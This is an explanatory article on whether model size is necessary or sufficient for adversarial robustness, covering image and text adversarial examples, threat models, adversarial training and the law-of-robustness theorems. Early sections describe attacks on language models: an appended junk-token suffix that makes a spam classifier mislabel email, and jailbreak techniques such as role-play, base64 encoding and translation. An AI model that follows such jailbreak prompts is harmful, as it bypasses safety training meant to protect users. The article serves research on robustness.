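# Whether model scale is necessary or sufficient for adversarial robustness

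## Adversarial robustness, scale, and the two questions

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses examples to adjust the parameters gradually until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A small image classifier may have a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more.

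More parameters make a model better at most things, which raises two questions about robustness: whether a model must be large to be robust, and whether size brings robustness by itself or only together with training against attacks. On the first question, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that image classifiers need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images correctly. On the second, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger language models are not consistently more robust without safety training. These findings are compatible because they answer different questions.

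### An altered photograph and an altered email

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err, usually while a person would still judge it correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy created the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007 on their scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, now labelled it a gibbon.

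To find the pattern, they computed the gradient of the network's loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) with respect to every pixel value. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss. They kept only its sign and changed every pixel by the same small amount in that direction.

Such a small change can matter because its effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values and $\epsilon = 0.007$, that shift is about a thousand times the average weight. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

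The text case comes from Howe and colleagues, who trained language models to classify email as spam or legitimate. One legitimate message is an automated notice that a schedule download has failed and needs manual intervention. The attack appends ten tokens (words or fragments of words) beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick", chosen to make the classifier mislabel the message. A human reader sees an office notice with junk at the end. In another task, the model only has to decide which of two words is longer, and it is told to ignore everything after the second word. The attacker again adds ten tokens of junk.

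### What the attacker may do

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows about the model. For images, the attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers write this as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and the subscript means that only the largest change to any one pixel value counts.

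Under a common rule for text, the attacker can add a suffix of fixed length but cannot change the original. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{47}$ suffixes, which is too many to try, but the set is finite and well defined.

Free-form prompts have no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the training includes attacked examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists role-play, requests in an encoding such as base64, and translation into less common languages among the techniques. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the limit applies only to images. The attacker of an image classifier has to stay close to the original, because swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog changes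 the right answer too. A harmful reply is wrong whatever the prompt was, so the attacker of a language model can write anything. They also point out that resisting small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. A classifier that passes the 8/255 test may still fail if the image is rotated or a sticker is added.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients, as in the panda case. Assuming such access is often unrealistic, but it gives a better test of the worst case. Even white-box tests are less conclusive for jailbreaks than for images, because text comes in discrete units and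 gradients are a poor guide to which words to swap. Rando and colleagues noted that human attackers were still finding better jailbreaks than automatic search.

### Counting failures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the attack that the threat model allows. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it exactly as the probability that the model labels a random input correctly and gives the same label to every other input within distance $\epsilon$. This is usually impractical to compute for large networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, since a better attack might have found more failures.

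*VanillaBench* (2026) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The robust models it compares classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27–64% under attacks limited to 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% under the same limit in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack obtains the wrong or forbidden output. Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise a mistake might show lack of ability and have nothing to do with the attack. On this definition,

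$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy without attack} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Comparisons between model sizes depend on how robustness is measured. Suppose a small model is right on 80% of ordinary inputs and a large one on 95%, and attacks succeed on half of the inputs each model gets right. The large model has higher robust accuracy, 47.5% compared with 40%, even though it is no harder to fool.

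Jailbreaks add a further difficulty because a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these language-model judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success for the attacker. A small model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense can then score as badly as a large one that gives working instructions.

### A guaranteed radius

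Running attacks can show that a model breaks. Proving that it does not break takes a bound on how fast its output can move. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function $F$ is the largest rate at which the output can change per unit change of the input:

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

For a classifier, $F$ produces one score per class and the highest score wins. Call the gap between the winner and the runner-up the margin. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, Brau and colleagues state that the prediction cannot change anywhere within the radius

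$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the attacker's most efficient way to close the gap, which is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount $a$. This shrinks the gap by $2a$ but moves the list of scores a distance of only $\sqrt{2}\,a$.

Suppose an image scores 4.0 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and lower for everything else, and $L = 1$. The margin is 2.8, so the safe radius is $2.8/1.414 \approx 1.98$. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3072$ pixel values, so an attacker who changes each one by the full 8/255 moves the image a distance of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. That is less than 1.98, so no attack within the limit can change the answer. If $L = 10$ with the same scores, the safe radius shrinks to about 0.2, roughly a ninth of the distance the attacker can move the image, and the guarantee no longer covers the 8/255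 limit.

The network with $L = 10$ may still be robust at that image, because $L$ is a worst case over all inputs and the function may be much flatter near this one. In practice, people often bound $L$ by multiplying the constants of the network's layers, which usually gives a number far larger than the true one. The difference between "not provably robust" and "not robust" matters for the law of robustness, a theorem that relates parameter count to how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, because the theorem measures smoothness by $L$.

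### Training against attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs generated against the model itself as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $x$ an input with correct label $y$, $\ell$ the loss, and $S$ the set of changes the threat model allows. The inner maximization searches for the change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss under these changes.

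Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network of useful size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which repeats the panda attack in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The attack starts at a random point within the limit, moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range (the projection), and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 under a limit of 8/255. Without the projection, ten steps could move a pixel value 20/255 from its starting point, which would exceed the limit.

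Those ten steps also make the method compute-intensive. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network on its input. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one to compute the output and about two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. Each attack step takes about two, so ten take 20. One more pass computes the network's scores on the clean image, and the final update, which uses clean and attacked images together, takes six. The total is 27, nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

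Training on one-step attacks takes far less computation than training on multi-step attacks, and it can improve robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a network that classified handwritten digits and cut the network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, so the benefit came from choosing the worst direction. But one-step training sometimes fails without warning. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a run in which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data, while the network still resisted the one-step attack it was training on.

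The ten-step version might in principle have the same weakness. As Brau and colleagues note, an approximate attack finds only a lower bound on the worst loss, so adversarial training comes with no guarantee. However, when Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence about attacks that follow gradients within the same limit, but not about attacks outside it.

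### Four things people call scale

In its plainest sense, scale is the number of parameters. The word can also mean the amount of training data, the computation used in training, or the computation used on each query (for instance, when a model writes out more reasoning before it answers).

The four are hard to separate. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes computation equal to six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so doubling the parameters on the same data also doubles the computation. Models of about the same size can also differ greatly in the others. Howe and colleagues studied two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The largest Qwen2.5 model in their study has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens,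 sixty times as many. If one of these models resists attacks better than the other, parameter count is unlikely to be the reason.

A larger model needs more computation for each query, for the attacker as well as the owner. All the attacks that Howe and colleagues used run the target model many times, so larger models always took more computation to attack. "Harder to attack" can therefore mean only that the model takes more computation to run.

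### Necessary and sufficient for what?

The claim that robustness requires size is definite only once we specify a task, a threat model and a target, such as 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Even then, $N$ parameters could be necessary or sufficient at three levels.

| Level | $N$ is necessary if | $N$ is sufficient if | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
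| Existence | no smaller network meets the target, whatever its parameter values | some choice of values for $N$ parameters meets it | theorems on parameter counts |
| Training | a stated training method never meets the target on its training examples with a smaller network | the method meets it with $N$ parameters | theorems on what training finds; controlled experiments |
| Generalization | every smaller trained network misses the target on new inputs or new attacks | the trained network with $N$ parameters meets it on both | theorems on robustness to new inputs; tests on unseen inputs and attacks; comparisons of released models |

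In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished whether a robust network exists from whether training finds it. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any function, including robust ones, so if a robust function exists, some network size is sufficient to approximate it closely enough. This does not show whether training will find the right parameter values, and ordinary training does not particularly favor them, since its objective does not include attacks. The dispute over whether size works "by itself" belongs at the training level and above, because it concerns whether the stated method is ordinary or adversarial training.

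Some results carry over from one level to another. If no small network meets the target on a set of examples, no training method will produce one that does. And if a trained network stays robust on new inputs and against new attacks, then a robust network of that size exists. The reverse inferences fail. If a small network is fragile after training, it may be too small, or the method may be bad. In Pan's collapsing run, the same network had been far more robust one epoch earlier. A theorem about fitting the training examples, including mislabeled ones, also doesn't rule out a smaller network that ignores the noise and does well on new inputs.

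Controlled experiments, including those used to fit scaling laws for image classifiers, vary size while holding the method fixed. They can show by example that scale is sufficient against the attacks tried. Showing that it is necessary is harder, because somebody may later find a better way to train the small network. Comparisons of released language models are even weaker evidence about size, because data, safety training and size all change from one model to the next. But they can provide counterexamples, since a very large model that falls to a simple jailbreak shows that its size was not enough, given the training it received.

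## Theorems that smooth fitting needs many parameters

A theorem can cover every possible setting of a small network's parameters, so it can show that a robust network has to be large, which is hard to show by experiment. The best-known results of this kind are versions of the law of robustness.

### One neuron per data point

The law began as a conjecture. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered networks of the form

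$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \psi(w_\ell \cdot x + b_\ell).$$

Each of the $k$ terms is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the $d$ input values, adds a constant and applies a fixed function $\psi$, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The data are $n$ random points on a sphere of radius 1. Each point's label is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen by a coin flip, so there is no pattern to learn and the network can only memorize the labels.

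They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits the data exactly satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\sqrt{n/k}$$

for some fixed constant $c$. Earlier work had shown that about $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorize the labels. At that size the conjectured bound is of order $\sqrt{d}$, and bringing it down to a constant takes about $n$ neurons. Smooth memorization would therefore cost $d$ times as many neurons as plain memorization. With 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, that is 50,000 neurons where about 16 could do the fitting.

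It is easy to see that $n$ neurons suffice. Bubeck and colleagues gave this network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 10\,y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot x - 0.9).$$

Random points in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so $x_i \cdot x_j$ is close to 0 for different points. Neuron $i$ is active only in a small cap around its own point, where $x_i \cdot x$ exceeds 0.9. At $x_i$ itself the product is 1 and the neuron's term equals $y_i$. The whole function has a Lipschitz constant of 10 on the sphere, however large $n$ and $d$ are (within limits). The conjecture amounts to the claim that no network with far fewer neurons than this crude construction can fit the data about as smoothly.

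They also trained networks on such data and recorded the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. As the dimension grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant with $n$ neurons and rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ with $10n/d$ neurons. At the time, they could prove the conjecture only in special cases, such as $n$ close to $d$.

Each neuron has $d$ weights and two other parameters, so a network with $k$ neurons has about $p = kd$ parameters. In terms of $p$, the conjectured bound is $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

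### The general law

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of this form for almost any model with $p$ parameters, including deep networks. Under three assumptions, with high probability over the training data, every function $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sigma^2-\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \widetilde{\Omega}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right).$$

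The symbol $\widetilde{\Omega}$ means "at least of this order", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The left side is the condition that the model's training error is below the noise level.

Each label is $y = g(x) + z$, where $g(x)$ is the average label for input $x$ and $z$ is the noise. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of $z$, and the theorem needs it to be positive. Without noise no such theorem could hold, because $g$ itself might be smooth and take few parameters to write down. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabeled. If that share of labels coded $\pm1$ were flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ would be $4 \times 0.033 \times 0.967 \approx 0.13$. Even a perfect predictor of the average label would then have a mean squared training error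 near 0.13. A network with a training error of 0.05 would be $\epsilon = 0.08$ below the noise level, having fitted some of the mistakes.

Isoperimetry is the assumption about the inputs. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c$ if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

Smooth functions in high dimension are almost constant because $d$ is in the exponent. With $d = 3{,}072$, $c = 1$ and inputs of length about 1, a function with $L = 1$ differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most about four inputs in ten million. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property when suitably scaled, as do some curved surfaces inside a larger space.

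A single isoperimetric distribution is a poor model of a classification task, because a smooth function is nearly constant on it and so cannot separate cats from dogs. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, as long as the number of components is small compared with $n$. Each class can then have its own cluster, and the function can have a different average on each one. It is an open question whether photographs are distributed even approximately like this.

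The last assumption is that the parameters lie in a region of diameter $W$, and that moving them by a given distance changes the function's output by at most $J$ times that distance. $W$ and $J$ enter the bound only through a logarithm, so they can be quite large, but some limit is necessary because a single real number of unlimited size can serve as an index into an enormous list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a strange fixed activation function. It fits three quarters of the labels of exponentially many points, with a Lipschitz constant of only about $d^{3/2}$.

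Their theorem covers only bounded weights, so it did not settle the original conjecture, which allowed weights of any size. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) has the same limit. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear activation, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. If the whole function is smooth, every bend must therefore be slight, however large the weights. This lets Shmalo count functions instead of parameter settings. The conjecture is still open in general for activations without kinks.

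### Why a small class of smooth functions cannot fit noise

The proof starts from one fixed function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the function has Lipschitz constant $L$. Its average value is at least 1 away from $+1$ or from $-1$. Say it is far from $+1$. To fit the data, the function has to equal $+1$ at about half of the training points, and by isoperimetry the chance of this at any one point is at most $2\exp(-d/2cL^2)$. The points are independent, so the chances multiply. Without the constants, the probability of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about

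$$\exp(-nd/L^2).$$

Training uses the data to select one of the many functions in a model class. If the class has $N$ members, all with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), which is at most $\exp(\log N - nd/L^2)$. This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or equivalently, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$.

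Networks with real-valued parameters form an infinite class, so Bubeck and Sellke lay a fine grid over parameter space. For any network, some network on the grid has outputs within $\epsilon/8$ of its own on every input. A grid of $(1+60WJ/\epsilon)^p$ points is enough. The logarithm of that number is $p$ times a logarithmic factor, and substituting it for $\log N$ gives the law.

On a computer, the class of networks is finite. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, a given design has at most $2^{32p}$ networks, so $\log N$ is at most about $22p$. Take $n = 50{,}000$, $d = 3{,}072$, $c = 1$ and $L = 10$. The chance of a deviation of 1 at one point is again about four in ten million. The chance of such deviations at 25,000 points is about $10^{-159{,}000}$. A class therefore needs at least $10^{159{,}000}$ members to have a fair chance of containing a fit, which takes about 16,500 32-bit parameters.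 The shorthand $p \approx nd/L^2$ gives 1.5 million for the same case. The argument establishes how the requirement grows with $n$, $d$ and $L$, but the constants that the shorthand drops can change the number by a factor of a hundred.

For approximate fits, the key fact is that a function can get below the noise level only by correlating with the noise. Except on rare samples, a fit that is $\epsilon$ below the noise level has

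$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\,z_i \ge \frac{\epsilon}{4}.$$

For a fixed smooth $f$, the values $f(x_i)$ vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$ around their average. Multiplying these deviations by noise that averages to zero, then averaging over $n$ points, gives about $L/\sqrt{nd}$, which is far less than $\epsilon$ when $L$ is small. The average value of $f$ also contributes little, because the noise nearly cancels over the whole sample. The rest of the proof is the same as before.

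### A lookup table that meets the bound

The law would be less interesting if robust fitting in fact took far more than $nd$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke show that it doesn't, with a function that places a bump at every training point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\; b(\|x-x_i\|), \qquad b(0)=1,\quad b(r)=0 \text{ for } r\ge 1.$$

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about $\sqrt2$ apart, and with high probability no two are closer than 1. If each bump falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of one half, the bumps do not overlap, the function equals $y_i$ at every $x_i$, and its Lipschitz constant is 2. Specifying the function takes the $d$ coordinates and the label of each point, or $n(d+1)$ numbers.

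With fewer parameters, one can store each point less precisely by projecting the data onto $p/n$ dimensions, which takes about $p$ numbers to record. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper by the same factor. The Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the lower bound from $p \approx n$ (up to logarithms) to $p \approx nd$.

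This construction only stores the training set. A new random point lies about $\sqrt2$ from every stored point, so the function outputs 0 there. At the existence level, $nd$ parameters are both necessary and sufficient to fit such data smoothly, but the function that proves sufficiency is useless on new inputs.

### CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, so $nd$ is about $1.5 \times 10^8$. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor $\epsilon/\sigma$, the law gives these values:

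| Parameters $p$ | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 1 million | 12 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 150 million | 1.0 |
| 267 million | 0.76 |

These values assume inputs scaled to length about 1. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 moves a mid-gray image by about 6% of its length. That could change the output by only 0.06 if the Lipschitz constant is 1, but by about 3.5 if it is 55, which is more than the distance between the labels $-1$ and $+1$.

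Researchers have already trained networks of 267 million parameters against attacks on CIFAR-10, which exceeds the law's threshold of 150 million. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues reached only 74% robust accuracy, with about a quarter of test images still misclassified under attack. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a necessary condition. Some models, such as those built on random features, remain fragile at any size. The threshold also rises as the training set grows, because additional or generated images count toward $n$.

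The table leaves out constant factors, which can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) states a version of the bound with explicit constants, including a factor of $\epsilon/512$, where $\epsilon$ is at most 1. With that factor, the 55 in the first row becomes at most 0.11. A bound this small adds nothing, because any function that equals $+1$ and $-1$ at two points of the unit sphere already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The table therefore shows only how the bound grows, and its absolute values rest on a guess that the true constant is near 1.

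Bubeck and Sellke made the same kind of guess for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and called the exercise highly speculative. Images of digits fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the "effective dimension" of that part may be much lower than 784. Taking $d$ to be between 15 and 150, they estimated that robustness would need $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. Using the full 784 would give 47 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, networks became robust on MNIST somewhere between $2 \times 10^5$ and $3 \times 10^6$ parameters. The law does better than the old rule of one parameter per training example, which would predict 60,000, but its predicted range spans a factor of ten and depends on a dimension that nobody knows well.

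Their best-known forecast applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has about $1.4 \times 10^7$ images with roughly $2 \times 10^5$ pixel values each. Assuming an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count, they predicted that good robust models would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They suggested that ImageNet might lack robust models simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

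This forecast is sensitive to the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the forecast to $40 \times 1.4 \times 10^7 = 5.6 \times 10^8$ parameters, a size that networks had already reached. They expect a higher figure because, for isoperimetry, a $d$-dimensional surface of small radius $r$ behaves as though its dimension were $d/r^2$. A 40-dimensional surface of radius 0.2 would count as 1,000-dimensional, which brings the forecast back to $10^{10}$. Without a measurement of that radius, the evidence does not favor either figure.

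Bubeck and Sellke listed other gaps between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem uses Euclidean distance, while the experiments limit how much each pixel can change. Nobody knows the noise level of MNIST, so they tentatively equated it with the test error of good ordinary models, a few percent. The most serious gap is that the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while experimenters report robust accuracy on test images. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that good robust test accuracy implies a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, but called the true relation among the three a "fantastic open problem".

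More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up that problem, and one of their lemmas shows why the relation is not simple. If an attacker can move an input by a distance $\rho$, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a robust training error of at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\text{training error}}+L\rho\right)^2.$$

The model's error on new data is at least $\sigma^2$, because no model can predict fresh noise. With the earlier figures of 0.13 for the noise level $\sigma^2$ and 0.05 for the training error, and with $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.06$, the robust training error is at most 0.08, while the robust test error is at least 0.13. Fitting noise smoothly therefore protects the training examples, but the robust error remains higher on new ones.

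### Distillation, early stopping and depth

A small network made by compressing a large one is still subject to the law's bound for its own size if it fits the noisy labels. This includes distillation, in which the small network learns to imitate the large one's outputs. The theorem covers all functions in the small network's class at once, so it doesn't matter how the parameters were found.

Bubeck and Sellke also cover compression by deleting parameters, where the choice of which ones to keep can depend on the data. Keeping $s$ parameters out of $p$ allows at most $p^s$ choices, which adds at most $s \log p$ to the logarithm of the class size. For a parent network with $10^{11}$ parameters, $\log p$ is about 25. The parent's size therefore affects the bound only through a logarithm, and it would take an exponentially large parent to substantially weaken the bound. Peter reports that Kumar,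 Luo and Sellke later refined the count for sparse networks by including how much information the choice of kept parameters carries about the data.

Stopping training early is a more promising way to avoid the bound, which applies only to functions that fit the data below the noise level. A network whose training ends at that level falls outside it. Bubeck and Sellke point to experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in which early stopping helped adversarial training. However, even outside the bound, a small network that ignores the noise may be unable to represent a robust version of the underlying pattern, a possibility the law does not address.

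For networks with $D$ layers, the general bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. Taken at face value, this suggests that adding parameters through depth is better than adding them through width. The extra factor appears because the effect of changing one layer's weights can grow as it passes through the other layers. If the product of the layers' largest stretching factors stays moderate, which many training methods try to ensure, the dependence on depth nearly disappears. Bubeck and Sellke knew of no example in which depth actually improved smoothness in this way. In convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in the image, each shared weight counts once toward $p$.

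Squared error isn't essential either. They also derived a version for any bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the output. In that form it is a statement about generalization. For a finite class of functions with Lipschitz constant at most $L$, the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data is at most of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log N}{nd}},$$

plus terms that shrink as $n$ grows. Without smoothness the usual bound has $\sqrt{\log N/n}$, so a smooth class can be about $d$ times larger in $\log N$ before the guarantee fails. A model that fits noise has a large difference between the two losses, which means that its class must be either large or steep. Das, Batra and Srivastava extended the law to a broad family called Bregman divergence losses, which includes common losses for classification.

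### Inputs without isoperimetry

The factor $d$ in the law comes entirely from isoperimetry, and weaker assumptions about the inputs give weaker requirements. Peter assumes only exponential concentration, under which large deviations are rare, but less rare than for a Gaussian. The original rate still holds if a measure of model complexity, roughly $p$ times a logarithm, is at most $61n$. Above that threshold, the guaranteed bound falls to about $n\sqrt d/p$.

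That exception covers the most interesting case, because a network with $nd$ parameters is far beyond $61n$ when $d$ is in the thousands. For such data, the proof shows that a constant Lipschitz bound requires about $n\sqrt d$ parameters. Peter constructs a distribution and a model class that attain this lower rate, so the rate is not just a weakness of the proof. But the construction applies only when the complexity exceeds $2^{28}n$, so it does not show what happens at practical sizes.

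Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. They used a general concentration inequality that does not involve $d$ to obtain a bound of order $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$. Unlike the original law, this bound holds for any way of measuring distance, including the per-pixel limit.

| Assumption on the inputs | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Parameters required for a constant near 1 | The same for CIFAR-10 |
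|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ | $nd$ | 150 million |
| Exponential concentration, large $p$ | $n\sqrt d/p$ | $n\sqrt d$ | 2.8 million |
| Inputs in a ball of radius 1 | $\sqrt{n/p}$ | $n$ | 50,000 |

Wu and colleagues infer that a moderate number of parameters, of order $n$, may be enough on real data. They note that a model with $10^6$ parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a weaker lower bound shows only that this method of proof cannot rule out small models, not that they suffice. The CIFAR-10 observation doesn't decide between the two laws either, because the original law would also give $10^6$ if the effective dimension were 20.

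The $\sqrt{n/p}$ bound may also never be informative. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that any function with values between $-1$ and 1 already obeys a concentration inequality that ignores smoothness. An inequality based on the Lipschitz constant improves on this one only if it is sharper for constants above 1, and general inequalities for a ball of radius 1 are not. Peter notes that Wu and colleagues themselves showed that fitting below the noise level at all takes about $n\epsilon^2$ parameters. Substituting that number for $p$ in $\epsilon\sqrt{n/p}$ gives 1, so the bound is at most of order 1 for every model large enough to fit the data.

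Wu and colleagues present their bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for weights of moderate size, but their restatement of the conjecture replaces the number of neurons, $k$, with the number of parameters, $p$. Since $p$ is about $kd$, their bound is weaker than the one originally conjectured by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

Their other result concerns whether size can be sufficient. A model with any number of parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of order at least $\epsilon n^{1/d}$ to fit below the noise level. This is because some points come close together as more of them enter a ball of fixed size, and noise gives these neighbors different labels. If $n$ is exponentially large compared with $d$, no network is large enough to fit the noise smoothly. More and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order starting from the error under attack, although for functions with small error their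 bound also depends on how far the attacker can move the input.

The effect is small for images. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and even with an effective dimension of 10 it is only about 3. Wu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that owners of very large datasets might discard some data or pad the inputs with extra dimensions, which makes sense only if they intend to fit the noise.

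### Distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers. A classifier outputs a label, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps from one class to another. The scores behind the label do have one, but dividing them all by 100 divides the constant by 100 without changing any prediction. The constant also measures only the function's steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke observed that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. Such a function has steep spikes at the training points and is flat almost everywhere else.

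Von Berg and colleagues replaced the constant with an average. For a classifier $f$, let $h_f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that gets a different label. Their measure, class stability, is the expected distance over the data distribution:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[h_f(x)].$$

They consider a finite class of $N$ two-way classifiers and write $p$ for $\log N$. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and even the best classifier in the class has an error rate of at least $\epsilon$ on new data. Under mild further conditions, with high probability, every classifier whose training error is $\epsilon$ or more below that best rate satisfies

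$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\epsilon}}\right\}$$

for some absolute constant $K$. If $p$ is about $n$, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$. For the dimensions of CIFAR-10 that is about 2% of an input's length, less than the 6% that an 8/255 attack can cover. An average distance of order 1 requires $p$ of order $nd$, as in the original law.

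The result covers networks that the original theorem does not, such as those with step-shaped activations or weights restricted to a few values. The argument does not extend directly to infinite classes, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip every label when all scores are close to zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio does not change when the scores are rescaled, is never larger than $S(f)$, and satisfies a similar law.

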